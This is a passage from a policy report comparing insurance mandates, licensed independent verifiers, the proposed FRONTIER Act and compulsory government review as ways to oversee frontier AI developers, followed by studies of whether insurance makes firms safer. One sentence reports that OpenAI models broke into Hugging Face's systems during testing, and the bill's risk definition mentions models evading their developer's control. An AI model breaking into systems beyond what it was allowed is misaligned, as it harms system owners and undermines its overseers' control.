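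Fathom (2026) puts more weight on the government's power to revoke a certifier's licence. In its view, the law should set one public standard, let certifiers improve their methods, and remove certifiers whose work fails in practice. A company that only certifies AI developers would lose its whole business if it lost its licence. The threat would be weaker if only two or three certifiers existed, because removing one might leave some developers without a qualified assessor.

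### State experiments

California's failed SB 813 came closest to Ball's bargain, since it would have given certified developers a liability shield. Developers could have continued to operate without certification.

Connecticut adopted a weaker version in SB 5, a broad AI law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont on 7 May 2026 to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The law's certification pilot begins in July 2027. Victims can still argue that a certified developer was careless, so they give up less than they would have in California, but developers also have less reason to join. Virginia has only ordered a study.

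### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more demanding proposal, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license IVOs. It would place developers in three tiers, and those in the higher tiers would also have to meet the obligations of the tiers below.

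| Tier | Which developers belong | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register with the government; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
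| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Revenue and spending totals include affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't avoid a tier by splitting into subsidiaries.

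A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both financial thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years but earned only $4 billion would need an auditor but not an IVO. One that kept its best models for its own use and sold little could also stay out of the top tier. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods let developers below them produce dangerous models.

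The annual auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. A developer with a lax framework could pass every audit, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for what the framework must contain.

### What the IVO would judge

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only three ways a model could do this: by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it;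 or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The IVO would have to decide whether precautions were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. It could therefore approve a model with a substantial chance of disaster if it expected the model to cure enough diseases or create enough wealth. Evaluators who can tell whether a model can help build a weapon have no special ability to estimate its economic value, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite decisions because they guessed differently about the benefits.

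The assessment would cover the models a developer released and those it used only internally. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though it could impose reasonable security rules. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the IVO followed the rules, the developer could not negotiate over a draft before the government saw the findings.

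After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it had responded or planned to respond. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would send the government an account of the findings and publish a redacted copy of the report. If new evidence overturned an earlier assessment, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident.

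These deadlines would alert the government to problems faster than they would force developers to fix them. A developer would face penalties for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or misleading the government. The listed penalties don't clearly cover a developer that answers a damning report on time but changes little. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when developers must correct problems, and those rules might close this gap. Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

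If an IVO decided that inadequate precautions posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then consider an emergency order against the model. The IVO would have no power of its own to stop the model.

### Licences, conflicts and penalties

An IVO would apply for a licence under the US House of Representatives bill by submitting a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the application only after finding that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

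The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously departed from it or lost its independence, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if it broke its other duties under the law. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, which could partly offset the temptation to please a paying client. It also gives them a reason to report trivial problems, to protect themselves in case the model later fails.

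The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to issue them. The rules must require IVOs to disclose their funding and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. For the annual auditors, the bill itself bans financial interests in either direction and any payment that depends on the result. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether IVOs were independent and whether there were enough to meet demand.

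Demand matters because the largest developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the requirement would not take effect.

Victims of a catastrophe could almost never sue an IVO that had approved the model. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even then, the IVO would not be liable if it had followed its legal duties and the applicable rules. Small evaluators might refuse the work without this protection, since a single mistake could cost them far more than they own. But the protection leaves them with much less at stake than an insurer would have.

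Ball's plan would protect developers from some lawsuits in return for accepting oversight, whereas the FRONTIER Act protects the overseer and gives developers no liability shield.

Most violations would carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued, and the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. That would be heavy for a developer that earned just over $5 billion in three years, but tolerable for a company with annual revenue in the tens of billions.

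Registration is the only paperwork the bill makes a condition of operating. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a fee. The bill does not require a safety test for registration, and the penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year.

The proposals therefore differ in how much they control entry to the industry:

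| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | A developer must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator |
| Ball's plan | No | Certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | No | Certified developers would have gained a liability shield |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | A certificate helps a developer's defence in court |
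| FRONTIER Act: registration | Yes, if large | Unregistered developers may not operate, but they need not pass a safety test to register |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Yes, if very large | Developers face penalties for refusing assessment but do not need the IVO's approval to release a model |

### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that don't single out AI developers.

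A state could not require developers to obtain a safety certificate before releasing a model. Connecticut's pilot might survive, because it imposes nothing on developers that stay out. The effect on a state insurance mandate is harder to predict. Insurance is not one of the three areas, but a developer could argue that forcing it to open its models to an underwriter amounts to requiring outside assessment.

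This clause has become the main obstacle to agreement. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the clause controversial and criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to chair their caucus, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

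Outside auditing itself is less divisive. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, listed it among the measures that the large developers and safety advocates both already supported. OpenAI has partly backed the approach.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

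The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and neither chamber has passed it. Unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in its forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), that a Republican White House makes the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

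## The case against leaving control to insurers and certifiers

Insurance mandates and licensed certifiers both leave most judgements about a developer's safety to private firms. Some critics think insurers and certifiers would be too weak to make developers safer, and want the state to set and enforce the rules itself. Others worry that insurers and certifiers would have too much power and shut out companies that should be free to operate.

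### Why premiums may not reward safety

The case for requiring insurance depends largely on insurers charging careful developers less. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that they will. American officials once hoped that cyber insurance would spread good security practices, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little to strengthen security, and they base their doubts about AI insurance on that record.

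Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, first argue that insurers lack data on AI failures. When they wrote, few laws required companies to report these failures, and companies had strong reasons to hide them. Insurers therefore heard mainly about failures that were too visible to conceal or that ended in a lawsuit. Sometimes nobody can tell that AI played a part. In their example, an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware that exploits it, and the victim's insurer may never learn about the tool.

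The data insurers do collect soon goes out of date. Attackers change their methods when their targets adopt new defences, and AI systems change quickly, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's.

An insurer could make up for this by examining each developer closely, but that is expensive and takes specialists whom most insurers don't employ. Cyber insurers mostly send questionnaires instead. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot some old accounts. A developer could likewise answer that it tests its models for dangerous abilities, and the insurer would not find out whether the tests were any good. Experts also disagree about which safeguards an insurer should demand.

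Competition discourages closer checks. An insurer that insists on a week of intrusive testing may lose the customer to one that only sends a form, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press for light assessments, as they have in cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers therefore base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. This pricing may keep the insurer solvent, but it doesn't reward a company for taking more care. Suppose two developers with the same revenue each pay $10 million a year in premiums, and one spends $5 million on better containment. Its premium stays at $10 million, and the insurer keeps whatever the containment saves in claims.

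Some of these problems would be smaller for frontier AI. Insurers would have more reason to scrutinize a few developers buying billions of dollars of cover than thousands of companies buying cyber policies. If developers had to buy from a single mutual or a forced pool, as Trout proposes, the insurer could insist on testing without losing customers to a rival. Reporting has also improved since 2025. Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 72 hours, according to CSIS.

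The lack of agreed safeguards would remain a problem under any of these designs, although perhaps not for basic precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM survey in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls on their AI systems. An insurer could demand access controls without waiting for new research. But these figures don't show how many companies without a breach also lacked access controls, so an insurer can't use them to estimate how much the controls would help.

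Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can manage some AI risks. Crashes involving self-driving cars are hard to hide and may become frequent enough for insurers to predict them well. But insurers would have almost no past cases to study for a biological attack planned with a model's help.

These critics want laws that apply before anyone is hurt, starting with mandatory incident reports, audits and tests. They praise California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their risks and safeguards. The law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. These measures are much milder than giving a public agency the power to decide which models developers may release.

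### Insurance as damage control

Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, another insurance law scholar, had already argued more generally in 2022 that it is over-optimistic to think insurers can make accidents rarer than they would be if nobody had insurance. Supporters of regulation by insurance claim that insurers can do this, which goes further than saying that insurers try to limit the moral hazard their own policies create, as they clearly do.

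Suppose a group of uninsured trucking firms would have 100 accidents a year. Once the firms buy insurance, they become less careful, and the number rises to 130. The insurer responds with inspections and driver training, which bring it down to 110. The insurer can truthfully say it prevented 20 accidents, but the firms still have ten more than they would have had without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz call this kind of prevention damage control rather than regulation.

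Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue defended the opposite view in a 2012 law review paper, which the Cato Institute published in condensed form. They pointed out that regulating a firm takes information, expertise and motivation. In their view, government regulators have no general advantage in information and are not paid according to results.

The effect of insurance on how careful firms are depends largely on how careful they would be without it. If the trucking firms already paid in full for every accident, insurance could easily make them less careful. In arguing for a mandate, Trout assumes that frontier developers take too little care to begin with, which gives an insurer more to correct. He still has to show that insurers would correct it, and Abraham and Schwarcz doubt that they would.

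### Compulsory government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to examine powerful models itself. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out compulsory licences. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), released by his office the same day, Gottheimer said the plan "lacks real teeth". He praised the cooperation that followed Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, but argued that the country could not count on every developer to behave as well.

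In November, Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for its review, or up to 60 with an extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

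Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. An insurer would face the same difficulty, since judging whether a model could help with a radiological weapon may require classified knowledge. By contrast, IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act as relying entirely on private audits after training, with no federal agency able to veto a release.

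If the NSA misses its deadline, the bill allows the developer to deploy the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar deadline in another proposal, because such a review can hold back models only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The NSA's workload would depend heavily on what counts as a substantial modification, since developers update their models often.

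The review, like any check at release, would come too late to prevent harm during development. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

Support for a government veto extends beyond Gottheimer's bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

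### Would a public agency know any more?

A public agency may lack the same information that insurers lack. Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same problems in choosing safeguards and preventing catastrophes. Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious reactor incident would occur about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report put the figure at once in 20,000. Trout says only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. This shows that officials with more technical resources can do worse than insurers, but one comparison can't establish which would judge AI better.

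Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage reckless expansion, but this answers only part of Schwarcz and Wolff's objection, because a developer would still get no discount for making the same activity safer.

The state's main advantage is that it can compel disclosure from every developer, including uninsured ones, but using that power can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that an incident serious enough to report still had no settled definition.

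Officials may not need to write detailed technical rules at the start. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but can judge a company's practices better than they can prescribe them. It recommends starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Broad principles adapt more easily to new models but take more resources to enforce, so the paper also calls for governments to build up their capacity urgently.

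A system of licensed certifiers would still need government staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that without federal workers to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### When no one will insure an activity

Insurers could gain too much private power because they are free to refuse coverage. CSIS warns that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity that no one will insure is effectively prohibited. If insurers exclude AI from their standard policies, as many are preparing to do, a small manufacturer could have to stop using it even though no legislature had voted to ban it. If insurance were mandatory, a frontier developer that no one would insure would have to shut down.

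Small businesses have the least protection. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm paying $2,000 a month could therefore recover at most $24,000 from OpenAI for most kinds of harm, even if a faulty answer cost it millions. A loss that a large company might absorb could bankrupt a small one without insurance.

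Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They say existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it, and they expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. This is consistent with Abraham's doubt that insurers reduce risk, because insurance could become cheap and widely available without making anyone safer.

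CSIS wants to repair AI insurance. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports of routine failures and mandatory reports of severe ones. It also wants state and federal officials to review the new exclusions and make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Under its plan, Congress would prepare a *government backstop*, a promise to pay losses above what insurers and the industry could cover. Governments would also license IVOs and help develop standards for them to use. CSIS discloses that Fathom, which developed the IVO idea, sponsored its research.

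CSIS accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism. It says cyber insurers priced risk without reducing it because they couldn't see inside their customers' systems and never pooled their incident data. It hopes IVOs and the database would let AI insurers do better. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory incident reporting, but they would not wait for insurers to use it.

### Queues, fees and small developers

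A shortage of certifiers could be enough to keep firms out of the market. Suppose a law required a certificate before release, and five certifiers could each assess four developers a year. If 30 developers applied, ten would have to wait. Established companies with long-term contracts would probably be assessed first, and a start-up could run out of money while waiting. The danger is much smaller under Connecticut's voluntary pilot, which is limited to five IVOs, and under the FRONTIER Act, because neither makes release depend on a certifier's approval.

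Fees could also favour large companies. A $5 million assessment would take 10% of the revenue of a developer earning $50 million a year, but only 0.1% for one earning $5 billion. Insurance could have a similar effect, and Trout admits that a badly designed mandate could protect well-resourced firms from competition. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that the audits and data-sharing rules in the June draft could put developers' trade secrets at risk.

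The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers. The June draft applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act reserves continuing IVO assessment for its highest tier. A start-up below these thresholds would not have to queue for assessment. But the smallest developers have the least money to compensate victims, so exempting them from an insurance mandate would leave out the firms for which Shavell's judgment-proof argument is strongest. Tiers for developers would also not help the small manufacturer whose insurer excludes AI.

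A mandate could instead require more cover as a developer's activity grew, which Weil's plan would allow. A developer with 10,000 users might then need far less insurance than one with a billion. This suits harms that increase with use, such as bad medical advice, but is less suitable for a dangerous experiment, which could cause a disaster before the developer had any customers.

### Who answers to the public?

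Voters can remove a legislator who writes a bad safety rule, but they can't remove an insurer. CSIS acknowledges that insurers need not consider the public interest beyond its effect on their own losses. State insurance regulators check that insurers are solvent and treat customers fairly, but generally don't tell them which risks to cover. An IVO would answer to the public more directly, because the government could revoke its licence.

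CSIS replies that detailed federal regulation has often been politically impossible, or out of date by the time it passed. Congress debated cybersecurity for decades, but its main laws covered only narrow areas. Lawmakers could also decide how much risk is acceptable and leave private experts to measure it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't keep those roles separate, because an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is partly a political decision. Government review would not guarantee openness, since the NSA might have to keep many of its findings secret.

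### The facts in dispute

The camps differ over how much power private firms should have, but they also disagree about five questions of fact:

- Do insurers reduce risk? Weil and Trout think they can if the law gives them enough to lose. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to set premiums by size and sector, without rewarding safer developers.
- Can developers buy enough cover? Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to grow, while CSIS thinks it needs better data and perhaps a government backstop. Trout would have developers insure one another against the largest losses.
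- Will certifiers be honest about the companies that pay them? Fathom relies on the threat of losing a licence, but Weil expects certifiers to be lenient in order to keep their clients.
- How easily could developers evade a requirement? They might use a captive insurer, stay below a threshold or keep their most dangerous models for internal use. Some of these methods would also work against a government review.
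- Who can make a developer stop? An insurer can cancel a policy and an IVO can alert the government, but Gottheimer and the Senate negotiators want the state to be able to hold back a model directly.

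## Whether insurers make the firms they cover safer

Researchers can compare insured firms with uninsured ones, or one kind of insurance with another. The second comparison can show that one kind prevents more accidents, but it doesn't reveal any carelessness that both kinds have caused, which was the problem in Abraham and Schwarcz's trucking example. Even so, the clearest evidence that insurers prevent accidents comes from the second comparison.

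### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

Steel tanks buried under petrol stations rust, and the fuel that escapes can reach drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to hold at least $1 million of cover per leak, to pay for the clean-up and for harm to others. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up their own funds. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the funds' costs.

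By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Indiana kept its fund throughout. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared the three states to see whether private insurance reduced leaks, using records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003.

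| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to replace or upgrade old tanks. But the number of leaks per 100 sites fell by about 1.5 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounted to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

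The size of the effect depends on the comparison used. Michigan started with the most leaks, so it had the most room to improve. If its rate had dropped by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at 3.5 leaks per 100 sites instead of 2.56. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a substantial improvement.

Insurers' premiums gave owners a financial reason to replace risky tanks. In 2004 the insurer Zurich charged as little as $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, which Yin and colleagues estimate cost about $2,700, mostly in interest. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that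 stayed open throughout the period. The rest came from Michigan's owners closing their leakiest sites sooner.

The insurers could check a tank's age and material before setting a price, and regulators also helped. Federal law required leak detectors from 1993 and set a fine of $11,000 a day for owners who failed to report a suspected leak, and state inspectors visited the sites. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can still achieve what fines and safety rules cannot, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and often ignore the rules.

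The Michigan study compares private insurance with a flat-rate state fund, so it shows what can go wrong if a government backstop for AI charges every developer the same rate, but not whether insured owners took more care than uninsured owners would have. State funds were also reluctant to punish careless owners. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators sometimes paid owners who had broken the technical rules, because refusing would have delayed the clean-up. A public fund for victims of an AI disaster would face the same pressure to pay.

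### Drivers under observation, and drivers who are merely insured

Car insurance offers a test of whether people take more care when an insurer can watch them. One large American insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months to record mileage, speed, hard braking and driving at night. Customers got a small discount for taking part, and those who drove well paid less when they renewed. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) analysed the insurer's records for more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

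Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer for monitoring, so comparing volunteers with everyone else would have exaggerated its benefit. Jin and Vasserman instead compared each volunteer's claims during the monitored period with the same driver's claims afterwards, and used unmonitored drivers to adjust for general trends. Volunteers made 23% fewer claims in the monitored period than afterwards. Most had the device for only part of that period, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for all of it would have reduced claims by about 30%.

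The result may not apply to drivers who refused the device, since they may be less able or willing to change how they drive. Only 10–20% of new customers completed the programme. Jin and Vasserman estimate from a model that the average driver disliked being monitored as much as losing $93. They also predict that if the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors, it would offer smaller discounts and monitor fewer people. Requiring AI insurers to pool what they know could likewise weaken their incentive to monitor customers. Pooling accident records would weaken it less than making insurers share their private assessments of each customer.

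Ordinary car insurers have no such device, so they can't tell who speeds. They set prices mainly by the driver's age, the car, the location and past accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studies what happened when states made this kind of insurance compulsory, using data from every state and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998.

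A simple comparison of states would mislead here too, because dangerous roads may affect how many people buy insurance. Cohen and Dehejia therefore looked only at changes in insurance that the new laws caused. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each one-point reduction led to about 2% more road deaths, apparently because newly insured drivers took less care.

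Together, those two figures imply that a typical law increased deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia tested for that increase directly, one test found slightly fewer deaths after states passed the laws and another found slightly more, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, now illegally, drove more carefully, which partly hid the effect. That may be right, but the 2% estimate still depends on the assumption that the laws affected deaths almost entirely through the number of insured drivers. An earlier study they cite, by Derrig and colleagues, found no significant effect on deaths.

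*On the Road Again* used data on American states from 1982 to 2006 and found that traffic deaths tended to be higher where states had raised the minimum amount of car insurance they required. Studies of pollution insurance in China by Chen and colleagues (2022) and Shi and colleagues (2023) also point towards moral hazard, in this case among industrial firms.

The two main car studies are compatible. In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads people to take more care when the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less when it can't. Insurers could observe the care taken by monitored drivers, but not by most drivers between 1970 and 1998. Neither study shows that monitored, insured drivers are safer than uninsured ones.

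### Boilers, anaesthesia and crash tests

Supporters of regulation by insurance often rely on histories of whole industries. These cover longer periods and larger improvements than the studies above, but are much weaker evidence of what caused the improvements.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. It had a direct financial reason to find cracks before a boiler exploded, and an inspector could see many of the defects that mattered. But owners who paid for inspections were probably more careful to begin with. Over the following decades, manufacturers also built better boilers and states adopted safety codes, so a fall in explosions can't show how many the insurer prevented.

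Anaesthesia looks like the strongest case of insurers improving safety. Malpractice premiums rose sharply in the 1970s, and insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by creating the Closed Claims Project. Its researchers study settled claims to learn how patients were harmed, then recommend safer practices. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose authors include several insurers, doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

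Other accounts report even larger improvements. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a survey of research, cites one review that put the later death rate at 1 in 200,000, but notes that the review gave no data to show whether the change was statistically significant.

An insurer's role is clearest at Harvard's hospitals. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1986) describes how questions from the hospitals' malpractice insurer prompted a committee to look into preventable accidents. In 1985 the hospitals adopted standards for monitoring patients during anaesthesia. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reports that between 1976 and 1988, anaesthesia alone caused 11 major accidents in more than a million operations at nine Harvard hospitals, and that only one of them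 came after the standards took effect.

The difference was not statistically significant. The standards were in force for only about a quarter of the period. If operations were spread evenly and the standards had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 11 accidents to fall in that quarter, and chance alone would produce one or none about a fifth of the time. Accidents were so rare that a million operations at nine hospitals were too few to show whether the standards reduced them.

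Trials of individual devices have the same problem. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and sounds an alarm when the patient's blood oxygen drops. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which oximeters reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33–67%. The trials found no significant effect on deaths, but they were too small to detect one. Insurers probably helped make anaesthesia safer, since they encouraged precautions that prevent a known cause of death. But new drugs, equipment and training arrived over the same decades, and nobody has separated their effects from the insurers'.

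Insurers pay for crash testing to change how manufacturers design cars, rather than how their own customers behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety publishes ratings of how well cars protect people in a crash, and manufacturers redesign their cars to score better. Regulators can then raise the legal minimum, and the institute makes its tests harder. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and attributes much of the improvement to the ratings.

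The comparison is between older and newer cars, which also differed in ways the ratings didn't cause. Trout cites a much larger improvement, a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but says only that insurers contributed to it. Better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws contributed too.

Even so, crash testing suggests a way for insurers to improve safety without accurately pricing how careful each policyholder is. They could jointly pay for public tests of AI models, and developers might make their models safer to earn better scores and win customers. This would work best for failures that customers care about, but a business choosing an AI model may care little about whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

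### The hopes for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is closer to AI than any of these, and its record is less encouraging. It began as protection from lawsuits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims who learned of a breach could sue, so companies wanted insurance against the cost. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

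In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Supporters expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Companies would install better security to get the discounts, as building owners install sprinklers to lower their premiums. Insurers could also change their requirements every year when they renewed policies, while a government might take years to pass one rule.

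The market grew, but insurers didn't learn much about which defences to reward. Most relied on the questionnaires and crude pricing that Schwarcz and Wolff criticise. In 2019 and 2020 there was a surge in *ransomware*, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurers faced far more claims than they had predicted and raised their premiums sharply.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the surge showed how little insurers knew about predicting or preventing attacks. It is good evidence that insurers forecast badly, but weaker evidence about whether insurance made companies safer, because it doesn't show how many attacks the same companies would have suffered without insurance.

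Insurers also had limited money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that among companies with cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of losses in the average breach. Across the economy, insurance pays for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses. An insurer that bears so small a share of the losses has little reason to pay for an expensive inspection. A company that expects to bear most of the loss itself still has reason to protect itself.

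### What changed after the ransomware losses

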